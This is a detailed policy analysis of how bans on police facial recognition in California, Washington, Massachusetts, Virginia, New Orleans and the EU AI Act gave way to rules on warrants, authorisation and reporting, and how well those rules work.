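The voting record in LegiScan's *CA AB1215* (2019) makes this explanation plausible. The three-year version needed 21 votes in the Senate and got 22, with 15 against, on 11 September. The Assembly accepted the changes the next day, and the governor signed the bill on 8 October. The seven-year version never came to a vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have opposed it.

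AB 1215 was already narrow when the Assembly first voted on it. It covered only images from officers' cameras, so police could still run a search on a face from a street camera, a shop's security footage or a social media photograph. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), an analysis of a later bill, cites press reports that Los Angeles police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009. It also cites reports that 140 Californian agencies had used or tried Clearview AI, a company that built its database from photographs on social media and other websites.

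Ting's definitions were still broad within that scope. Police could not ask another agency or a company to run a search for them, which is how San Francisco officers later got around their own city's ban. An "officer camera" included any similar device that an officer carried, such as a phone or tablet.

### What the ban stopped in San Diego

Ting presented the bill as a way to act before police adopted the technology, and CalMatters reported that Californian police were not yet using it. But officers in San Diego County had been scanning faces with handheld devices since 2012. Their Tactical Identification System compared street photographs with about 1.8 million police mugshots. More than 30 agencies shared 1,309 phones and tablets, and officers made more than 65,500 scans between 2016 and 2018, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

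In October 2019 EFF wrote to the association of local governments that ran the system, demanding that it comply with the new law. The association suspended the system from 1 January 2020, cut off every user's access and decided not to renew the software contract when it expired that March. The San Diego Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019), an order to all members of the force, ended their use of the app on the same date. The order described the law as a general ban on police use of facial recognition software, which was broader than the law itself.

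It is hard to measure how much the ban hindered policing. A San Diego police captain told Voice of San Diego, a local news site, that officers still had to identify people and now had to drive some of them to the station to do it. Staff of the Senate's public safety committee found no evidence in the first two years that the ban had significantly hampered the police. But none of the agencies that Voice of San Diego surveyed had tracked which scans led to arrests or prosecutions, which weakens both the case that the ban was harmless and police lobbyists' claim that the scans had prevented countless crimes. There was better evidence about who had been scanned. A Georgetown University researcher told Congress in 2019 that San Diego police had scanned African Americans up to 2.5 times as often as other people.

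The ban's effects continued in San Diego after it ended. None of the surveyed agencies had immediate plans to bring the technology back in 2023, though none ruled it out. During the ban, the city had also passed an ordinance requiring a public impact report and a council vote before its police could use the technology, with an exemption for officers on federal task forces.

### How the ban ended

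Legislators tried twice to prolong or revive the ban. Each time they cut the term to three years, as they had in 2019.

| Bill | Term first proposed for the ban | Term after amendment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1215 (2019) | Permanent | Seven years, then three | Became law and expired on 1 January 2023 |
| SB 1038 (2022) | Permanent | Three years | Fell two votes short in the Senate |
| AB 1034 (2023) | Ten years | Three years | Stalled in the Senate |

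Before the ban expired, Senator Steven Bradford wrote SB 1038 to make it permanent, but at the last minute he agreed to a three-year extension instead. On 26 May 2022 the Senate voted 19 to 9 in favour, with 12 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1038* (2022). The bill needed 21 votes to pass, so the ban lapsed. If the 2019 law had been permanent, its opponents would have needed 21 votes to repeal it, and only nine senators voted against the extension.

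Two senators from the San Diego area, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, supported the ban in 2019 but did not vote in 2022, when their votes would have saved it. Jones's office explained that "the studies are still pending". Unfinished studies would have been a reason to continue a directive moratorium, which lasts until a condition is met, but because the ban had a sunset clause, the uncertainty helped to end it.

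Circumstances had also changed since 2019. Voice of San Diego reports that several governments had retreated from their restrictions as crime rose during the pandemic, and that elected officials were citing federal research showing better accuracy. Such changes are the usual argument for a sunset clause, which makes legislators reconsider a judgment that may be out of date.

Lori Wilson, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced AB 1034 in February 2023 to restore the ban for ten years. The Assembly's privacy committee cut this to three years because the technology was changing quickly. But the committee's own analysis noted that movement and wide-angle lenses, which cause errors in body-camera footage, were unlikely to change. It cited a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was moving. The bill passed the committee by 7 votes to 2 and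 reached the Senate, where it was on the inactive file, a list of bills not up for a vote, by mid-2024. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1215* (2019) now lists AB 1034 under a title about labour law in the construction industry, which suggests that legislators reused the bill for an unrelated purpose.

### Rules in place of the ban

Ting declined the ACLU's request to carry the 2022 extension, Government Technology reported, and in 2023 he proposed regulating facial recognition instead. He argued that even colleagues who had voted for the three-year ban would not support a permanent one, and that the ban's expiry had left police with no state limits on the technology. His office also cited marked improvements in the technology's accuracy (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2023).

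His new bill, AB 642, would set procedural rules for all police use of facial recognition. *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition* (Wu, 2023) reports that the bill would let police use only software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested and scored at 98% accuracy or better. Police would need a written policy, a record of every search and an annual report. They could not use the technology to identify peaceful protesters, and they could not arrest or search anyone because of a match alone.

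AB 642 covered far more than the expired ban but was looser on the one use the ban had forbidden. It set no limit on where an image could come from, so police could have matched faces from body cameras in real time. Ting said his rules and Wilson's ban could both pass, and the privacy committee agreed that the two bills could be reconciled. The committee approved AB 642 9–0 on the same day as AB 1034, despite opposition from more than 50 civil rights groups. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which reviews bills for cost, then held it, and it died on 1 February 2024.

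Ting's next attempt, AB 1814, kept little of AB 642 beyond the rule that a match could not be the sole basis for probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest or search. A judge could not issue a warrant on a match alone, and officers had to "examine results with care". The bill dropped the accuracy test, the search records and the annual reports. Its June 2024 version let someone wrongly arrested in breach of the rule claim up to $25,000 in damages. Under the ban, AB 1215, a person could ask a court only for an order or a declaration.

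### Whether the "sole basis" rule prevents wrongful arrests

Opponents of AB 1814 included people wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested over a theft from a shop he had not visited since 2014. The match carried a printed warning, in capitals, that it was only an investigative lead and "not probable cause to arrest". Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading* reports that Williams said the police had already done what the bill would require, "but it didn't help".

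The rule against using a match as the sole basis for an arrest can fail even when officers follow it, because the extra evidence often comes from the match itself. The software picks out people who look like the suspect. Police put a photograph of one of them in a line-up, and a witness chooses it because it looks like the person they saw. The police now have a match and a witness, which satisfies the rule. But the witness has only confirmed the resemblance the software found, which an innocent lookalike would also have.

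The ACLU of Northern California said that almost all the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had happened in places with the same requirement. It did not list the places, and few cases were known. An opinion piece in the Sacramento Bee counted seven nationwide in April 2024, six of them arrests of Black people. Any arrests the rule prevented would not be publicly known. The cases therefore show that the rule does not always protect innocent people, but they do not show that it never does.

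Ting replied that the alternative was worse, because police could already use facial recognition without anyone's permission. He called the bill a first step that left cities free to pass their own bans. The California Police Chiefs Association argued that the technology solved serious crimes, citing the identification of a gunman who killed five people at a Maryland newspaper in 2018. That example supports allowing facial recognition, but it doesn't show whether the rule would stop false arrests.

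The possibility of damages is a better answer to the objection. Police could ignore the warning on Williams's match with little consequence, and AB 1814 would have exposed them to damages for ignoring such a warning. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814* (2024), a staff analysis, identified several obstacles to collecting damages. Police did not have to tell suspects that they had used facial recognition, so few people would know they had a claim. Without search records, a court would struggle to establish the basis for an arrest. The bill also left unclear how much extra evidence was required, and a match plus a minor similarity to a description might be enough. According to the analysis, the Constitution probably already forbade most arrests based on a match alone.

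The staff suggested notice to suspects, some form of record-keeping and limits on which databases police could search. Notice and records would have made breaches easier to prove, but the line-up problem would have remained unless the additional evidence had to be independent of the match. Ting had promised in 2023 that an arrest under AB 642 would still need "independent, substantial evidence".

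The two sides also disagreed about what the absence of a law meant. Ting thought it let police do as they liked. The ACLU thought it left a legal grey area, which a statute regulating facial recognition would resolve in favour of the police, so a weak rule would be worse than none. The ACLU's argument depends on police or courts treating the grey area as a reason for caution, and the record in Los Angeles gives little sign that the police did.

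AB 1814 died in the Senate's appropriations committee in August 2024. Police groups had helped defeat the extension of the ban, and civil rights groups had helped defeat the rules meant to replace it. California was left with no statewide rule specific to police facial recognition, only local rules in some cities and general constitutional limits. The seven-year ban that Ting gave up in September 2019 would have run until 1 January 2027.

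## Warrants, policies and reports in place of police facial recognition bans

In 2020 Washington State adopted statewide rules on how police may use facial recognition instead of a ban. The stricter alternative there never got beyond a proposal. California's legislators later failed to pass a similar law. By the end of 2022, Massachusetts, Virginia and New Orleans had their own rules. Before those rules, Massachusetts legislators had passed a near-ban, and Virginia and New Orleans had prohibitions in force.

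### Washington: two moratorium bills

The first proposal was a directive moratorium. Representative Ryu and eight colleagues introduced the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019) in January 2019. It barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition until three things had happened:

1. The attorney general had certified that independent testers had examined the five most widely sold systems under working conditions, and had found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age.
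2. A task force of 15 people from communities with a history of being watched had reported on what government use would do to their civil rights.
3. The legislature had passed a law finding that the first two conditions were met and setting limits on use.

The first condition would have been very hard to meet, because a large enough test will find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter in practice. The penalties were also heavy. Courts could not admit evidence obtained in breach of the bill, and anyone an agency had unlawfully scanned could claim at least $1,000.

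Five weeks later the House Appropriations Committee replaced all of this with a single rule. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), an officer could not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Phil Ting's last bill in California relied on the same rule, but Washington's version included no damages for breaking it. The moratorium did not pass that year.

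Representative Debra Entenman tried again in January 2020 with HB 2856, a moratorium ending on 1 July 2023. Unlike its predecessor, it also covered shops, restaurants and other private premises open to the public. A task force with 15 seats for advocacy groups and one for the police would study the technology in the meantime. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020), nine members of the House technology committee, from both parties, recommended the bill and none recorded a dissent.

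The opponents who testified were the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, a business association, and two companies that sell equipment to police, Axon and Motorola Solutions. They argued that the technology helps solve serious crimes and that police learn to treat a match as a lead, like an anonymous tip. They also said that a moratorium would eliminate the technology, but that there was room to agree on how police should use it.

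### How an approval became a filing

The bill that became law, SB 6280, came from Senator Joe Nguyen. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, a blog post welcoming the law, mentions that Nguyen was a Microsoft employee. Since 2018, the company had called for a legal minimum standard to stop vendors from competing by being careless. It argued that debates over whether to ban the technology, including Washington's in 2019, had ended in gridlock, and that legislators achieved more when they considered how agencies should use it.

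The ACLU of Washington objected to changing the question in this way. It wanted the communities most exposed to surveillance to decide whether police should have the technology at all, and it thought that weak rules would make wider use look legitimate. When the House technology committee heard the bill, only Nguyen and Microsoft's representative spoke for it. The police chiefs, a trade association for security companies, the ACLU and defence lawyers all opposed it.

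The House made the Senate's bill much stricter before passing it by 63 votes to 33 on 6 March 2020. Under the House version, a police force needed its city or county council to approve its plan and later to adopt its report in a public meeting (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report ESSB 6280*, 2020). The Senate refused the changes and did not adopt the negotiators' first compromise. Both chambers passed a second compromise on 12 March, the last day of the session, by 53 votes to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. Each chamber had passed its own version by a larger majority (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280*, 2020).

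| | HB 1654, as introduced | HB 2856 | SB 6280, House version | SB 6280, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New police use | Prohibited until three conditions are met | Prohibited until July 2023 | Allowed if the council approves the plan and adopts the report | Allowed 90 days after the force publishes its report |
| Existing police use | Must stop | Must stop | Must stop until the force complies | May continue until the contract comes up for renewal |
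| Private premises | Not covered | Prohibited until July 2023 | Notice and consent | Not covered |
| Annual report on use | None | None | Yes, sent to a state office | None, except on warrants |
| Remedy for a breach | Evidence excluded, damages | Evidence excluded, damages | Court orders, legal costs, damages from businesses | None stated |

The most important change let an agency begin its report without the council's approval. In the Washington State Legislature's text of the House amendment, an agency could begin "only upon the approval of the notice of intent by the legislative authority", meaning the council. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), the final text, lets the agency begin "once it files the notice of intent by the legislative authority". The last four words make no sense after "files" and are apparently left over from the approval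 requirement that negotiators had removed.

The exemption for existing systems was also generous. It covered any system under contract when the law took effect on 1 July 2021. The governor signed the law on 31 March 2020, so a police force had 15 months to sign a contract and avoid the reporting duties until renewal.

Governor Jay Inslee vetoed the clause of SB 6280 that created a task force, because the budget had no money for it. Both moratorium bills had been based on the idea that legislators should study the technology before deciding about it. The task force was the last part of that idea left in SB 6280, and House members had cited it when defending the compromise. Entenman, who had sponsored the moratorium, called the final text "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*.

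### What a Washington officer must do

Suppose a detective has a picture of a robber's face from a shop's security camera and wants to compare it with the department's mugshots. The detective needs no warrant and nobody's permission. The duties fall on the department, which must have done the following before it started using the system:

- filed a notice with the council stating what the system is for
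- written an accountability report that covers the software, its false matches, its likely effect on civil rights, and how the department will store and share data
- taken public comments on the draft and held at least three community meetings
- published the final report 90 days ahead and sent it to the council
- trained the operators, and tested the system in working conditions if it will inform decisions with legal effects

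A detective may not search with a sketch or alter the picture in ways the vendor did not intend. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. The agency must keep a record of the search and tell a defendant about it in good time before trial. Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a presentation by the state's privacy office, lists the same rules for agencies.

Suppose the detective wants street cameras to pick the robber out as people walk by. The law requires a warrant for "real-time or near real-time identification", for following someone's movements over time, and for persistent tracking. Police need no warrant in an emergency, and a court order is enough to find a missing person or identify a dead one. But the law defines identification as matching a face to a person whose identity the agency already knows. If the robber is still unnamed, the search is "recognition",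 and a single recognition needs no warrant unless police go on to track the person. A court might read the section more broadly, but the definitions could allow live searches without a warrant where most people would expect one to be required.

Police need a warrant to run a live scan against a list of named people, so the ACLU of Washington overstates the case when it says that agencies may scan whole crowds without any restrictions. Its claim is closer to the truth for recordings, because police can identify everyone in yesterday's footage without a warrant as long as they do not trace anyone's movements from place to place. They may not pick people out because of their religion, politics or attendance at a lawful event.

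Politicians described the law as stricter than it is. The Washington Senate Democrats said in *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) that it limits facial recognition to gathering evidence of serious crimes under a search warrant. House Democrats likewise said police need a warrant or court order to use the technology outside emergencies. The enacted text has no such general requirement, and police can run an ordinary search of a photograph without a warrant or court order.

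Lawmakers first proposed making the absence of racial bias a condition for using facial recognition, but later made bias a subject for a report. HB 1654 would have kept the technology out of use until testers found no difference between groups. SB 6280 instead requires vendors to let outsiders test their software. If the testers find "material unfair performance differences", the vendor must produce and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days. Police may keep using the software in the meantime, and the law does not specify who judges the plan. Critics told the House committee that this amounts to experimenting on the people most likely to be harmed by mistakes.

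Microsoft replies that buyers cannot know how accurate a system is without outside testing, so vendors have too little reason to improve. That is a fair argument for testing, but it applies equally to testing before anyone uses the system. The security companies' trade association also complained that the requirement favoured large vendors whose products were already open to the public, and wanted the federal government's existing tests to count instead.

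The accountability report must also explain how the agency will deal with error rates above 1%. The law sets no maximum error rate and does not define the 1%. If it means one false match in every 100 comparisons, a search of 100,000 mugshots would turn up about 1,000 wrong people. If it means one wrong result in every 100 searches, a system with a 1% error rate is far more accurate. An agency could use either meaning in its report.

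When a decision has legal effects, the law requires review by someone with training and the authority to change it. The ACLU of Washington doubts that this protects anyone, because people tend to defer to a computer's answer. It also points out that the law lets agencies use facial recognition when deciding who gets housing, health care or food, as long as a person reviews the decision.

### What changed in Washington

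*Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech* (Block, 2023) found that the state's Administrative Office of the Courts had received no reports from judges of warrants for live facial recognition or tracking in the two years since the law took effect. Judges report a warrant only after it expires or they refuse it, so the reports would not include active warrants. King and Spokane counties could not search their records for this type of warrant, and a clerk in Pierce County looked through a batch and found none. A senior King County prosecutor expected to know of any such warrants and did not, but added that courts would probably seal them.

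This evidence could mean that police stopped using facial recognition in ways that need a warrant, never used it that way, or are doing so without asking a judge. The reports cannot show which is true, because police who skip the warrant produce no report. Washington Courts' *How and when do I file the Facial Recognition Report with AOC* shows that the courts did set up a reporting procedure for judges.

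It is also hard to establish how many police forces have filed accountability reports. Each force files with its own council, which posts the report on its own website. State agencies file with a state technology board, and WaTech, the state's technology agency, posts their documents on its *Facial Recognition* page. The House version would have sent every agency's annual report to the state privacy office, the one place where somebody could have counted them, but negotiators removed the annual reports.

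One notice that did reach the state board was unrelated to policing. In its *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (2023), the technology agency WaTech announced that it was considering biometrics for a system that would give residents online access to state services. The duty to give notice can therefore produce early disclosure when an agency chooses to comply. Block names four cities, Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond, whose police had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016. Nobody outside those forces seemed to know whether they still used it in 2023.

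Spokane County offers the best sign that the rules, or the controversy around them, changed a decision. In 2023 its sheriff's office bought video-analysis software for $150,000. The manufacturer, Briefcam, advertises facial recognition, but deputies said they had asked for the feature to be disabled, and a county commissioner told colleagues that nobody would use it under the contract. Keeping it would have required a report and three public meetings. The deputies may have wanted to avoid that work or a public argument, or they may have had no use for the feature. Before the law passed, the state's association of cities had called the reporting requirements "onerous" in *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (Swanson and Ewing, 2020).

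Some local governments have gone further than the state. In 2021, Bellingham voters banned police facial recognition, and King County banned its own departments from using it. The county ban had little immediate effect. It did not cover city police, and Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff country offices* notes that the sheriff's office had already said it did not use the technology. In Seattle, the council voted 7 to 2 in September 2025 to give police live feeds from hundreds more cameras, Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) reports. The chair of the council's public safety committee defended the decision partly by pointing to the system's ban on facial recognition, so in this case a local ban made it easier to expand another kind of surveillance.

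The state law's warrant section remains in the 2026 code, according to Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.080*.

### Massachusetts: from a near-ban to a court order

In August 2020, *New Laws and Proposals Target Government Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) described Massachusetts as close to passing a law and considering a more restrictive approach than Washington's. On 1 December, the legislature passed facial recognition rules as part of a police reform bill that followed the killing of George Floyd. According to Biometric Update's *Massachusetts partially bans police facial recognition use in latest reform bill*, police and other public agencies could not use facial recognition, except that police with a warrant could search the state's driving-licence photographs. The state would have to publish the number of searches each year.

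The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill 28 to 12 and the House passed it 92 to 67. Overriding a governor's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the House would have needed 106 votes. Governor Charlie Baker returned the bill, objecting to the facial recognition limits among other things, and legislators had to bargain because they could not override him. He signed a revised version on 31 December 2020.

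The revised law replaced the warrant with a court order that is easier to get. Instead of showing probable cause, police must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the search will produce information relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The officer then sends a written request to the state's motor vehicle registry, the State Police or the FBI, whose staff run the search. Police do not need the order to identify a dead person, or in an emergency that poses a substantial risk of harm.

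A judge would readily grant this order to the detective with the picture of the robber, because the robber's face is relevant to a real crime. The order does more to prevent searches unconnected to an investigation, such as an officer looking up a neighbour or a protester. Having another agency run the search may matter as much, because it involves a second set of people who keep their own records.

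Police must document each search and report it to the state's public safety office, which publishes the figures. These give the public a measure of how much police use the technology, which Washington's law does not. They count only the searches police carried out, so they don't show how often judges refused a search or how often officers decided that applying for one was not worth the trouble.

Legislators later tried to tighten the rule. Biometric Update's *Warrantless face-matching opposed in 2 US state capitals* reports that a joint committee approved House Bill 4359 for further discussion in 2024. The bill would have restricted use by most law enforcement and let the State Police run searches for only five purposes, including identifying a dead person or someone suspected of a felony. Other forces would have needed a warrant to request a search. The bill would have restored much of what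 Baker's objections removed, but it did not become law in that session.

### Virginia: a ban that lasted one year

Virginia's 2021 law barred local police, but not the Virginia State Police, from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. This was a pause that the legislature could end at any time, without the technology or its users first having to pass a test. Legislators of both parties supported the law, and a year later a new one, SB 741, gave local police permission to use facial recognition.

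The ACLU of Virginia opposed the change and asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it, as did nearly 900 people by email. Youngkin instead proposed amendments, which the group called inconsequential. It mainly objected that police would need no warrant and could search databases of millions of images, including photographs from social media. It also wanted further independent study before more forces had the technology, which is an argument for keeping the pause that Virginia was ending.

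Under SB 741, a police department must adopt a policy before anyone searches, either the State Police's model or one that meets the same standards. The software must have scored at least 98% in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests, the same threshold as in California's AB 642. An officer needs a reason the law lists, such as reasonable suspicion that the person in the picture has committed a crime, but does not need approval from a judge or anyone else outside the department. Police may not use the technology to track people in public in real time.

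Virginia's penalties are stronger than Washington's. An operator who searches for an unauthorised reason commits a misdemeanour. Each police chief must also publish an annual report on the force's use of the technology.

Virginia's rule on probable cause is also stricter than Washington's. Virginia police may not include a match in the sworn statement they give a judge when seeking a warrant, while Washington police may combine it with other evidence. Virginia's rule stops a judge from giving a match too much weight, but a witness at a line-up may still only confirm the software's choice. An officer could then describe the witness's choice to the judge and leave out the match that led to it. That judge would know less about how weak the identification was than a Washington judge who saw both.

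### New Orleans: logged requests and unlogged alerts

The New Orleans council banned police facial recognition in December 2020 and lifted much of the ban in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. The new ordinance allowed police to use the technology to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. An officer with a picture of a suspect has to send it to trained examiners at a state centre, who run the search. The police department has to report its requests to the council.

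In October 2023, Politico published an analysis of records it had obtained from roughly the first year. Police had made 19 requests, and 15 had led to a search. The other four had not, some because police had already identified the suspect and some because the crime did not qualify. Of the 15 people police searched for, 14 were Black. Nine searches produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The searches led to one arrest.

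Supporters of the 2022 change expected facial recognition to find violent criminals quickly, and one arrest in most of a year is weak evidence that it does. But the log also shows that police made few searches, each tied to a particular crime, as the people who wrote the rules intended. Fifteen cases are too few to judge the system's accuracy. Judging whether police chose unfairly whom to search for would require comparing the racial figures with those for suspects in all the city's violent crimes.

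The log was also incomplete. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 cameras that could recognise faces. When a camera matched a passer-by to a watchlist, software sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. No officer sent a still picture to the state examiners, and the department left these cases out of its reports to the council. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, including some for nonviolent offences, which the ordinance did not cover.

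The official channel produced one arrest in the period that Politico examined, while the unofficial automatic alerts produced dozens over two years. Police had an incentive to prefer the alerts, and nobody outside the department had a way under the rules to notice. The superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Post published its findings. Council members then proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live use.

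The council had to learn from a newspaper what its police were doing. Defenders of the alerts could say that they caught wanted people, some of them dangerous, in a city with a serious violent crime problem. That is an argument for changing the ordinance, which the council was free to do, but it does not explain why the police had not told the council.

### Whether anyone has said no

Few refusals of facial recognition searches are on record. In New Orleans, law enforcement, not a judge, turned down some requests because the crime was not on the list of those that allow a search. Washington's judges had reported no refusals by July 2023, but they had also reported no applications. Massachusetts counts the searches that take place, and in Virginia nobody outside the police can refuse one.

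A low number of refusals would not prove that approval is a formality, because officers who expect a refusal may not apply. The Spokane deputies gave up a feature that nobody had forbidden. But police may also follow the approval procedure for a handful of cases and get most of their results elsewhere, as in New Orleans.

Washington's House version would have been a better test, because it gave elected councils a vote on every system. Councils sometimes refuse surveillance technology when they have that power. Block reports that Seattle's council rejected the mayor's plan to spend $1 million on Shotspotter, a system that detects gunshots, after two members cited research suggesting that it failed to produce evidence of gun crimes. The council could refuse because the purchase needed its funding. Under the state's facial recognition law, a council receives the police force's report and must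 post it online, but has no vote on whether the force may go ahead.

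## The European Union: from a ban on live facial recognition to prior authorisation

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, requires police to get approval from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in a public place. Washington's negotiators struck out this kind of approval in 2020. Police cannot ask for approval until their country has passed a law allowing such use. The rule is strict by American standards, but it replaced a total ban that the European Parliament had voted for a year earlier.

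### From a pause to a list of exceptions

In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft White Paper on artificial intelligence, a policy document that the European Commission publishes before it proposes a law. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'* quotes the draft, which shows that the Commission was considering a "time-limited ban" on the use of facial recognition in public spaces by "private or public actors" for a definite period, "e.g. 3–5 years". During the ban, officials would work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

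The Commission had doubts about a ban from the start. It called a ban a "far-reaching measure" that could stifle the technology, according to Samsel's (2020) *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the draft set out five possible approaches to regulation and that the ban could have included exceptions for security projects and research.

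The White Paper came out on 19 February 2020 without the ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) wrote that the Commission had dropped it "at least for now" after various stakeholders objected to the leaked version. *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the list of potentially high-risk uses still included remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. On facial recognition in public spaces, the Commission now wanted only a "broad European debate", MIT Technology Review reported. Instead of facing a prohibition of several years, police could use the technology as far as existing law allowed.

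The Commission brought back a prohibition in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. This one had no end date, but it covered only live use by police and came with "a list of exceptional cases" (Bird & Bird, *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*). Police could still use the technology to look for a missing person, try to prevent a terrorist attack or search for the suspect in a serious crime.

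The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded on 21 June with *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). They wanted to ban automated recognition of human features in public places "in any context", and Computer Weekly lists gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and keystrokes as well as faces. Their main objection was that a live system must scan everyone who passes to find a few people, which they considered disproportionate whatever the purpose. The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification in public "means the end of anonymity in those places". Their opinion was only advisory, but campaigners were making the same argument. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), from the digital rights network EDRi, describes Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against what it calls biometric mass surveillance.

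In June 2023 a cross-party majority in the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live facial recognition, with no exception for the police. But the member states' governments, which also had to agree to the AI Act, wanted room for law enforcement. By November, the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The two sides reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and the Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 (Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*).

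| Text | Whose use it prohibited | Exceptions | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2020 | Public and private | Possibly security projects and research | After three to five years |
| White Paper, February 2020 | Nobody's | – | – |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Police | Listed cases | None |
| Data protection bodies, June 2021 | Everyone's, for any human feature | None | None |
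| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Public and private | None | None |
| AI Act, 2024 | Police | Three purposes, with a national law and prior authorisation | None |

The Parliament's negotiators gave up their ban on live facial recognition, but the Act is mostly stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal would have let police in urgent cases ask for authorisation during or after the use, with no deadline, and search for people suspected of listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Act gives police 24 hours to request authorisation and raises the threshold to four years. It also adds requirements for an assessment of the effect on people's rights, registration of the system and annual reports.

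### One request under Article 5

Suppose police learn that a man wanted for murder will pass through a city's main railway station at the weekend. They want software to compare every face on the station's cameras with his photograph. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits this "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of three purposes, and even then the police must complete the following steps.

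1. The police check their country's own law. Each member state decides whether to allow live use at all, for which of the three purposes and for which crimes. If the state has passed nothing, the request ends here.
2. They match the case to a purpose. The first is a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Another is preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third is finding a person suspected of a crime on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Murder qualifies and pickpocketing does not.
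3. They write a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.
4. They send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. It may agree only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought. It could approve the station for one weekend with one man on the watchlist. It should refuse a request to scan the whole city for a month for everyone with an outstanding warrant.
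5. They run the search, and notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. A match cannot be the only basis for a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest. This is close to the "sole basis" rule in American states and has the same weakness.
6. Each year the two authorities report to the Commission, which publishes combined figures for the whole EU.

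The form for these yearly reports must include the number of requests the courts or authorities decided and the results. None of the American rules has produced a count of refusals, so these figures could be the first good evidence of whether authorisation constrains the police or only creates a record of what they do.

If the police hear about the man an hour before his train arrives, they may start scanning at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. They may also register the system afterwards. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. According to Recital 35, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, they may keep images they acquired lawfully under another law. Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision, so a weekend search could be over before anyone rules on it. If authorisation were then refused, the police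 would have to delete the data, but they would already have scanned everyone who walked through the station.

Police do not need authorisation under the Act to identify someone they have stopped who refuses or is unable to give a name (*Recital 33*), which is a much smaller intrusion than scanning a crowd. The authorisation rule also does not apply to uses for purposes other than law enforcement (*Recital 38*). A shop that scans its customers is subject to general data protection law, which restricts the processing of biometric data but does not require a judge's approval. The pause the Commission drafted in 2020 would have covered the shop as well.

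A police force may also buy live facial recognition software and connect it to its cameras without breaking Article 5. For most of the practices in that article, such as building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet, the Act prohibits selling the system as well as using it. For live recognition by police, it prohibits only "the use". California's body-camera law, by contrast, also forbade police to install the software.

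### The lighter rule for recorded footage

If the police miss the man and search the station's recordings the next week, Article 5 does not apply, because comparison after a significant delay is not live use. The Act instead classifies the software as a high-risk system, and Article 26 sets the conditions for police use.

| | Live use (Article 5) | Recorded footage (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited | Allowed, with conditions |
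| National law needed under the Act | Yes | No |
| Crimes covered | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any crime |
| Authorisation | Before use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Before use, or within 48 hours |
| Use without authorisation | Only while an urgent request is pending | Allowed for the first identification of a potential suspect |

The last row matters most. Police ordinarily use a facial recognition search to name an unknown suspect in a picture, such as a robber, and they can usually do this without prior authorisation. The facts linking the person in the picture to the crime must be objective and verifiable, and police must not search recordings in an untargeted way with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The Parliament's 2023 text would also have banned facial recognition searches of recorded footage, except those a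 judge had authorised in advance for a specific serious crime.

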